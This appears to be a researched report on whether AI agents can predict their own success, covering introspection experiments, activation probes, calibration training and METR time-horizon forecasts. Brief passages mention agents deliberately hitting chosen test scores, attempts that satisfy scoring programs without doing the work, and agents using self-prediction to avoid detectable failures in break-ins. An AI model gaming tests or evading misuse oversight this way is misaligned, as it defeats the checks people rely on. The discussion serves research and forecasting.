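An agent can predict its successes fairly well without knowing anything about itself. Suppose it gives a one-line bug fix a 90% chance of success and a rewrite of a database engine 10%. Those predictions will probably be right, but a programmer who knew nothing about the agent could make them too, because the rewrite is hard for nearly everyone. Barkan and colleagues found that most models rank tasks better than chance, and a shared sense of which tasks are hard could explain most of this. Self-knowledge seems to improve predictions slightly on questions of fact, but there is little evidence either way for the long tasks that agents do.

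In the formula from educational testing, an agent's chance of success depends only on its ability a minus the task's difficulty d, so every agent finds the same tasks easiest. If this were accurate, an outsider who knew each task's difficulty could rank the tasks by the agent's chance of success, and so get the best possible AUROC, without knowing a. Self-knowledge could improve only the overall level of the predictions. It can improve the ranking only if agents also have particular strengths and weaknesses, which we can represent by adding a term s for each agent and task, giving a − d + s.

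*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether 20 models knew their own particular strengths on six benchmarks. The models agreed about which questions were hard, but they failed to predict where they would do better than other models. One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, but the researchers found that models trained to reason were solving the problems while stating their confidence.

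### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that an experiment must meet two conditions to show that a model inspects its own internal states. One is privileged access: the model's report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't reveal. The other is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Even a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large could be accurate without any self-monitoring. (Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.)

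Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups by a model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences better than chance, apparently by detecting its own activations. But the activations also reflected what the sentences meant. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary feature of the activations that was unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the test, a simple classifier that saw only the initial encoding of the words did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded by reading the sentences, without access to its own states.

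In the other kind of experiment, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, then asked whether they detected an injected "thought". They sometimes did, with few false alarms. This meets the condition of privileged access, because the text contains no evidence of the injection. However, the models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Claude's pattern of results in the original test, but they also frequently reported injections in the new trials. They still couldn't distinguish injections from prompt manipulations when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a possible answer.

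Singh and colleagues couldn't run their version on the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it. For predicting success, privileged access matters much more than second-order computation. An agent with a crude internal signal that occurred before its failures would be very useful, even if it had no thoughts about its own thoughts.

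### The case for privileged access

The best-known evidence that models have such access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own hypothetical replies, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in the training examples, the second model should have learned those patterns too.

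Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the difference. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time. When GPT-4o was given more examples of Llama's behaviour, its accuracy levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

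Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself: it works out internally what it would write, then reports the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when predicting whether Llama would be swayed by a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. If models do predict themselves by self-simulation, it offers little help to an agent facing a long software repair.

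Critics have questioned whether even the short predictions show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models differ in their training and tendencies, which could give each an advantage in predicting itself. Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a related argument that models are better at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but doesn't think these results show explicit awareness of its own processing. This similarity could still help a forecaster, although a closely related model would have much of the same advantage.

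Later results also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave, even without special training, but that performance doesn't transfer easily between tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found no such advantage on nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to pushback or misuses a tool. Models' general descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-specific knowledge. An October 2026 overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

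Some tests examine a model's choices rather than its self-descriptions. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. The highest correlation between a model's choice and whether it had answered the question correctly in an earlier test was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Features such as question length explained part of this correlation. After the researchers controlled for some of these features, several models' choices still reflected what they knew, though the controls may have missed other clues.

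*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found that no model did notably better than chance on a test of self-modelling when it had to reply immediately. When the models could reason first, several recent ones matched people. However, a model can use its written reasoning in place of self-knowledge, since an outsider could also make a judgment from that text.

### Can another model make the same predictions?

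To isolate what a model knows about its own chances of success, researchers can give another model the same questions and have it predict the first model's results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) did this with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on exam questions from many subjects. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted either model's results about equally well, with accuracies of around 78%.

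This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have been about as accurate, and a small advantage from self-knowledge could easily go unnoticed.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A model that perfectly predicted its own results on the factual questions could therefore predict another's with about 80% accuracy by reusing those predictions, without any information specific to the other model.

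Ashuach and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe read either that model's own activations or those of another model that had seen the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, a model's own activations predicted its results better on all three factual datasets, but not in mathematics.

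The advantage on facts was small. In a version that included the larger Qwen3-32B, it ranged from zero to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The difference between subjects makes sense if models remember different facts but struggle with the same kinds of mathematical problem. It also fits the small effect that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia in 2022. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test programming, which may depend on both remembered facts and the structure of the problem.

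### Predicting success from the task

An outside predictor can also work without any model's confidence or activations. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted the formula for ability and difficulty to published results from programming agents. They split an agent's ability into a part for its language model, θₘ, and a part for its scaffold, θₛ. With β for the task's difficulty, the chance of success is

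p = 1/(1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − β))

A regression estimated the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, using numerical features of each task. Some features came from a language model that graded the task on questions such as how much specialist knowledge it required. Others came from an open model's internal encoding of the task's text. The table shows the AUROC for new tasks in two collections of software repairs.

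| What the predictor used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only each agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Grades based on the problem description | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| All features, including the reference solution and tests | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Difficulties fitted to the actual results | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that agents scored on SWE-bench Pro when predicting their own success before starting work. They combine results from strong and weak agents, so a predictor can score higher by distinguishing the strong agents from the weak ones. The full set of features also includes the solution and tests, which an agent doesn't see while working on the task.

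Another result from the study better indicates how much shared difficulty can explain. For agents left out of the fitting, a predictor that used only other agents' completion rates on each task scored 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the abilities of the agent's model and scaffold, estimated from other combinations, raised the score to 0.93. Agents' own estimates are usually far less accurate, which suggests that they have much to learn about difficulty before a lack of self-knowledge becomes their main limitation. However, the predictor had a great advantage because it used other agents' results on the same tasks.

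### Reading a prediction from inside the model

A model might also contain information about its chances that it doesn't report. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for it in six open models, recording their activations after they had read a question but before they wrote anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and subtracted the average for those it got wrong:

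w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further a new question's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly. The researchers found the direction using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier, also trained on trivia, that used only an encoding of the question's text. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested.

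| Questions | Text of the question | Stated confidence | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On factual questions, the activations predicted success much better than the model's stated confidence did. A model can therefore contain useful information about whether it will succeed without using it in its estimates. But the activations predicted success no better than chance on the word problems.

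Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that isn't in the text. But they didn't test whether another model's activations would work as well. Ashuach and colleagues later found that they work almost as well. Much of the signal may represent how well known a subject is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, for example, the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whom almost any model would know.

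Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated how hard problems are for a model from how hard they are for people. They trained probes on mathematics competition problems that many school students had attempted, to predict both how hard the students found each problem and how often the model solved it. They repeated this at three levels of reasoning effort for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model.

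| Reasoning effort | Correlation with students' difficulty | Correlation with the model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

More reasoning made the model better at mathematics, but its activations became less informative about which problems it would solve. They remained just as informative about which problems students found hard. The model also wrote longer chains of thought for those problems, even when it could solve them reliably. Part of the decline may be statistical. Five attempts per problem give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and when a model solves most problems, the rates differ too little for a probe to detect much. Predictions from the text alone also got worse. Even so, an estimate based on what people find hard is likely to become less useful as a model's abilities diverge from theirs.

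### What happens when the model improves?

Predictions based on self-knowledge and predictions based on how hard a task looks can be identical for one model and different for the next. Suppose an agent is given 100 programming tasks, 50 that look easy and 50 that look hard. It completes 80% of the easy-looking tasks and 20% of the hard-looking ones. Both the agent and an outside observer predict exactly these rates.

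The developer then trains the agent to work with databases. Half of the hard-looking tasks involve databases, and the agent now completes 80% of those. Suppose it recognizes this and raises its estimates for them to 80%. The observer hasn't seen any new results and still estimates 20%.

| | Success rate | Average prediction | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before training | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
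| Observer, before training | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Agent, after training | 65% | 65% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Observer, after training | 65% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Before the training, no measure of accuracy could distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of difficulty. After it, the observer's Brier score is no better than it would get by predicting 50% for every task. (The agent's AUROC also falls slightly, because fewer of its tasks are now clearly hard.) An agent would make the same mistake as the observer if it judged only how hard a task looks, or if its view of itself came from text about older models.

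Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it anything new about predicting itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The model had partly updated its predictions, as privileged access to itself would allow. But it was predicting features of short replies, so the result doesn't show that an agent would notice if it got better at repairing software.

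How quickly an outsider's predictions become outdated depends on how the agent improves. Under the simple formula, adding one unit to an agent's ability raises a 20% chance of success to about 40%, a 50% chance to 73% and an 80% chance to 92%. An old estimate of difficulty would then give probabilities that are too low, but it would still rank the tasks correctly. In the database example, the improvement was uneven, so the ranking also became less accurate.

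New results can correct both problems. If the agent in the example still completed only 20% of database tasks, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing at least four out of five, so an observer who saw it do so would have good reason to raise the estimate. Ge and colleagues' method also requires such results, because it can't predict the success of an agent whose language model or scaffold is missing from the data.

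For forecasting, a present model's confidence may be more useful for measuring the task than for measuring the model. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) investigates whether one model's confidence can indicate how hard a question is for models in general, which would save testers from running many models on every new question. Testers could use such estimates to choose tasks for a future agent, then run the agent on a few of them to find how hard a task it can complete. But they couldn't infer from a present agent's low confidence that a future agent will fail.

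## Will later models judge their limits better?

Later models could get better at judging their limits as a side effect of general progress, or because developers train them to do it. So far, general progress has brought uneven gains, and many recent models are still overconfident. Targeted training has worked much faster, greatly improving the self-assessment of small open models with only a few thousand questions. However, the improvement may not extend far beyond the kinds of question they were trained on.

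### What general progress has brought

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by capability, measured as their average score on four benchmarks. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, as already described, and also seemed better at ranking short Python tasks. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend.

An earlier post by the same team, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found even less improvement. It compared five models from each of three families in three scenarios where a model would benefit from knowing its limits. The only trend in the nine combinations of family and scenario was that newer Claude models were somewhat better at deliberately hitting a chosen score on a test. The team had expected more improvement because they thought training on agentic tasks would teach models about their own abilities.

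They were also surprised that reasoning models had no advantage on longer software repairs. But that experiment included only two reasoning models from each company, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### How much can a few models show?

With only five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a model family can improve without the trend being significant. Suppose the AUROCs of five successive models scatter by about 0.04 around a flat best-fitting line. The 95% confidence interval for the true trend then runs from a loss of 0.04 per model to a gain of 0.04. If the last model scored 0.65, the model five releases later could score anywhere from 0.45, which is worse than chance, to 0.85.

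The Claude models' overconfidence fell steadily, which is unlikely to be luck. Even five models would line up in perfect order by chance only once in 120 times. But overconfidence can fall without any gain in self-knowledge. A model can't predict more than 100% success, so a model that completes 90% of the tasks can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points. If one model completes 50% of a set of tasks, its successor completes 90%, and both predict 92%, overconfidence falls from 42 points to 2 with no change in the predictions. Such a fall is more likely here because the Python tasks came from one of the four benchmarks in the capability score.

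The 2025 post supports this explanation. Barkan and colleagues adjusted the calculations in two of its scenarios so that every model started from the same baseline, and the Claude trend didn't appear in either. It appeared only in the scenario where a model's ordinary success rate could still affect the result.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own thinking, reports that smaller models are overconfident on all kinds of tasks and larger ones on difficult tasks. Tasks that were difficult become easier as models improve. If a test keeps the same tasks for years, its results will eventually show no overconfidence, even if each new model is as overconfident as the last about tasks near the limit of its abilities.

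More recent models still usually overestimate what they can do. Yang and colleagues asked models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, whether they would solve or delegate each of 490 mathematics questions. Every model chose to solve more questions than it got right in a single attempt. In November 2026, *EmbodiedMonitor* reported that eight recent models generally expected near-complete success before starting tasks in physical or simulated surroundings. Late in the tasks, all eight were still more confident in their judgments than their accuracy justified. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5, which mostly underrated the programs it rebuilt in *AgentTime*.

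### Training a model to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger model. They labeled each question "solve" or "delegate" based on the original model's five attempts at it. A mathematics question needed at least one correct attempt to be labeled "solve", and a multiple-choice science question needed at least three. The labels stayed fixed during training.

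They compared two ways of using the labels. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a written response word by word. In the simplest version, the response was just the label. In two others, it also included an explanation of why the label was right, written by the model itself in one and by a much larger model in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses, 16 for each question, and each ended with a decision. A decision earned a reward R of +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The training then made a response more or less likely according to how its reward compared with the others for the same question:

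A = (R − average reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

If 12 of the 16 decisions are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right decision scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The model learns nothing from a question on which all 16 decisions are the same. This was a serious problem because the untrained Qwen3 models chose "solve" almost every time. Yang and colleagues therefore began with the questions on which a model's 16 decisions differed. When they skipped this step, an 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of 490 mathematics questions after training.

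The table shows results averaged over the six models. Macro-F1 measures how well each model's decisions matched what it could do after training. Retained ability is the share of its original accuracy that a model kept.

| Training | Macro-F1, mathematics | Retained ability | Macro-F1, science | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Imitating the label alone | 0.48 | 34% | 0.39 | 20% |
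| Imitating the model's own explanation and the label | 0.71 | 88% | 0.61 | 88% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanation and the label | 0.71 | 91% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage in mathematics but only a small one in science, where both kinds of explanation worked better for the 14-billion-parameter model. Even in mathematics, Qwen3-4B made the right decision on only 87.8% of the questions after reinforcement learning. It could solve about 82% of them, so attempting every question would have been right nearly as often.

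### Why imitation can damage the ability being assessed

Training a model on the labels alone can make it worse at mathematics, even though the labels contain no wrong answers to mathematics questions, because the model uses the same parameters to assess a question and to solve it. The training gives it thousands of examples in which a one-word verdict follows a question, and the changes that make the verdict more likely can disrupt the long working that a solution needs. After this training, two of the Qwen3 models kept more than 80% of their mathematical ability, while both OLMo2 models kept 3% or less.

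Imitating a full explanation probably did less harm because it is closer to what the model normally does. Reinforcement learning departs even less from the model's usual behaviour because it adjusts the likelihood of responses the model already produces. Yang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original version.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause this damage. Two Qwen3 models kept about 99% to 100% of their ability when their original parameters were frozen and only a small set of additional ones was trained. Their macro-F1 still ranged from only 0.51 to 0.73, against 0.66 to 0.85 with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage can't come only from avoiding the damage. Mixing in examples of solved questions worked well for the larger model in mathematics, with a macro-F1 of 0.75 and no loss of ability, but the smaller model still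 lost 18% of its ability in science.

### Does the skill transfer?

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on subjects that the training hadn't covered. Two models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 in mathematics, close to the scores of models trained on mathematics itself. Training on mathematics transferred less well to science, where the models scored 0.63 and 0.51. On 722 programming problems, training on mathematics or science raised the smaller model's macro-F1 from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 and the larger model's from 0.41 to as much as 0.63.

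The models learned to decline most of the hardest programming problems. Before training, they chose to attempt at least 98% of them, although they succeeded on no more than 17%. After training, they chose to attempt between 11% and 33%. Their choices were less reliable on problems of medium difficulty. After training on mathematics, the larger model still chose to attempt 80% of these and succeeded on 32%.

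Macro-F1 overstates the improvement because the untrained models almost never delegated. The paper's success rates for attempted and delegated problems correspond to an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.65. Without such training, some leading models judged their chances about as well before attempting software repairs, although the tasks and models are very different. The transferred skill seems real but moderate.

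The trained models may also have learned which problems are hard for any model. To check, Yang and colleagues measured how often OLMoE, a model from another developer, solved each programming problem. The trained models' decisions matched their own success rates more closely than OLMoE's. The decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher in macro-F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE failed most often. This is evidence that the decisions are specific to the model, but a comparison with a more similar model might have shown a smaller advantage.

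### Confidence that tracks consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then tested them on topics left out of the training. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of the increase may come from how confidence was measured, since the untrained models stated a percentage while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their activations.

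The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something else that usually goes with it. A model gives every option a probability. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives the right option. Its consistency depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

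On arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on easy multiplications, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Its training had included harder multiplications and easy additions and subtractions. On medical topics further from the training questions, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy on medical or general science questions.

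The models learned early in training to track how consistent their answers were. They learned to track whether their answers were correct later, and only for questions similar to the ones they had practised on. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how consistent its answer is on any question, but learns which of its consistent answers are wrong only by seeing results, much as an outside observer would.

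These findings are compatible with the transfer that Yang and colleagues reported, because settled answers are usually right. For example, a model might give settled, correct answers to 60 of 100 unfamiliar questions and settled, wrong answers to 15. It might waver on the other 25 and get five right. If it attempts only the questions with settled answers, 80 of its 100 decisions about whether to attempt a question will be right, and its AUROC will be 0.75. But it will fail to flag any of the 15 settled, wrong answers, which are nearly half of its 35 wrong answers.

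Researchers could measure how much of the transferred skill comes from consistency by scoring the decisions only on questions where a model gives the same answer every time. If the model had learned to use only consistency, it would do no better than chance on these questions at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Yax and colleagues used only small models that answered without reasoning. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the researchers took the accuracy figures from the original models. A larger model that can check its work might catch some of its confident errors. But an agent that has misunderstood how a program works may write the same faulty repair every time, and its consistency would be misleading in the same way.

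### Training agents during long tasks

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied similar training to tasks with many steps. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to do simulated household chores, play text adventures and shop in a simulated online store. At every step it stated its confidence c that the attempt would eventually succeed. Once the outcome Y was known (1 for success and 0 for failure), every step earned a reward based on the Brier score:

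reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This encourages honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.43.

The table shows the AUROCs when Hathidara trained and tested the agent on recorded attempts.

| Task | Before training | After training | Using only step number and length of output | After training, with those two effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
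| Household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text adventures | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A high AUROC can mislead here. A long attempt has probably gone wrong, so counting steps alone predicts failure well, as the third column of figures shows. The last column suggests that the agent learned something beyond this, especially about shopping.

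Hathidara also trained the agent while it did household chores in the live simulation. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 when the agent earned rewards only for stating its confidence in the right format. Most of the gain came from the agent recognizing at the outset which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

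### Why a flat trend gives weak assurance

A past trend is useful for forecasting only if the process behind it continues. Barkan and colleagues measured what models could do when prompted, and developers may have made little effort to train those models to predict their own success. For most other potentially dangerous abilities, testers would consider testing without such training a failure of elicitation. A flat trend in untrained ability is weak evidence of what the same models could do after some training.

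The experiments suggest that such practice would take little data and computing power. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 mathematics questions and four graphics processors to raise Qwen3-1.7B's macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.84. Developers already run agents on huge numbers of tasks and record which attempts succeed, so they have the labels that Hathidara's method needs. They also have a commercial reason to use these labels, since customers want agents that ask for help when they need it.

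Models could become less overconfident without special training. According to the 2025 post, later models' training text will probably include research showing that language models are overconfident, and the models may learn to correct for it. This would lower their estimates but wouldn't necessarily help them tell which tasks they will fail.

Self-assessment may not suddenly become excellent. The successful experiments used small models, and most used short questions with definite answers. If a model's confidence on unfamiliar tasks mostly reflects how consistent its answers are, training can quickly reduce overconfidence while leaving many confident errors undetected. Still, a developer would learn more about how well its next model could judge its limits by training a current model to do so than by extrapolating from earlier models.

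### The value of knowing when not to act

Better self-assessment makes an agent more useful even if its other skills stay the same. Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B pass mathematics questions to a model more than 100 times larger. Alone, it got 60% of the 490 questions right. Accuracy rose to 73% when it could choose 96 questions to pass on, whereas passing on the same number at random would have given 65%. But knowing its own limits was not enough to get the most from the larger model, because the larger model can fail on the same questions. In a similar test on science questions, a small model failed on 49% of them. The larger model could have answered about 30% of all the questions correctly where the small one failed, and both would have failed on the remaining 19% or so.

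A model can also use self-assessment to choose what to learn. The researchers used trained models to pick medical exam questions that the models would delegate, leaving out the very easiest and hardest. Training Qwen3-4B on 2,500 of these questions raised its accuracy from 42% to 57%, while training it on all 50,000 available questions raised its accuracy to only 48%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B benefited only slightly.

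The 2025 post by Barkan and colleagues shows how much an agent can gain when failure is costly. Its profit formula is a more general version of the one for the contract experiment. An agent can complete a share f of the tasks it is offered, earns r for each success and loses c for each failure. If a and b are again the shares of solvable and unsolvable tasks that it accepts, its average profit per offer is

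profit = r · f · a − c · (1 − f) · b

If a success gains 1, a failure loses 1, and half of the tasks are within a model's ability, a model that judges its limits perfectly earns 0.5 per offer. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every task and earned nothing. When the researchers chose the best possible threshold for it, accepting only tasks it gave itself more than a 97% chance of completing, it earned about 0.1. Correcting its overconfidence therefore earned it a fifth of what perfect self-knowledge would have. To earn the rest, it would have had to get better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

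Being moderately good at judging which tasks it can do helps an agent only when the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy overall. Suppose an agent accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't. If it can do only one task in ten, it loses money and would do better to decline everything. If it can do nine in ten, it would do better to accept everything. The post reports the same pattern in real models, which beat these simple policies only within a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

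Profit also depends on the cost of failure. The next table gives the total profit of four imaginary agents that are each offered 100 tasks. Each agent can complete 50 of them and earns one dollar for every success.

| Tasks the agent accepts | Failure costs $1 | Failure costs $3 | Failure costs $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $0 | −$100 | −$400 |
| 35 it can do and 15 it can't | $20 | −$10 | −$100 |
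| 45 it can do and 2 it can't | $43 | $39 | $27 |
| Exactly the 50 it can do | $50 | $50 | $50 |

When a failure costs nine dollars, the second agent should decline every task, while the third makes a good profit. All four agents are equally skilled, but better self-assessment makes it worthwhile for the third to attempt work that is too risky for the second.

An agent's ability to predict its own failures is useful for both helpful and harmful work. A hospital could trust an agent to edit patient records if the agent reliably declined the edits it would get wrong. A criminal could have an agent attempt only the break-ins it would complete without setting off an alarm. Oversight that detects misuse through failed attempts would become less effective as agents got better at avoiding failure.

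## How are tests of present agents turned into forecasts, and how have the forecasts fared?

Agents' limits change with every new release. To forecast where they will be in a year, researchers test a series of agents, reduce each one's results to a number and extend the trend in that number. The best-known of these numbers is METR's time horizon, which has grown faster than the trend METR published in March 2025. Some forecasts of scores on particular benchmarks, made at about the same time, were too high, and others were too low.

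### From test results to a time horizon

A score of 60% on a set of software tasks means little to anyone who doesn't know the tasks. A team at METR that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) therefore proposed measuring agents in units of human work. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent usually works several times faster, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

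METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A single slow attempt affects this less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

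The agent then makes six attempts at every task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Human reviewers look for attempts that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. This is the formula for ability and difficulty from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

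h = 2^(α/β)

METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply that GPT-5's curve had a β of about 0.56 and an α of about 4.0, which gives the following chances of success.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
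|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. If the capability boundary is the range between 90% and 10% success, GPT-5's ran from tasks that take people about 9 minutes to tasks that take them about 34 hours. But the curve averages over tasks that differ in more than length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have predicted from a task's length alone which of these groups it belonged to.

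### From one horizon to a trend

METR plots the horizons of successive record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release date plays no part in the curve for each model, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow exponentially. They could have grown by a fixed number of minutes each year, but METR found that an exponential trend fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear one. If T is the doubling time in months, the forecast for m months ahead is

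future horizon = present horizon × 2^(m/T)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older set had become too easy. In May 2026 it had warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

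The next table projects the 27-hour figure forward at four growth rates that METR has published. The middle two columns show the growth over twelve months and the resulting horizon. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 3.3 times | 89 hours | mid-2030 |
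| 131 days (models since 2023) | 6.9 times | 186 hours | early 2029 |
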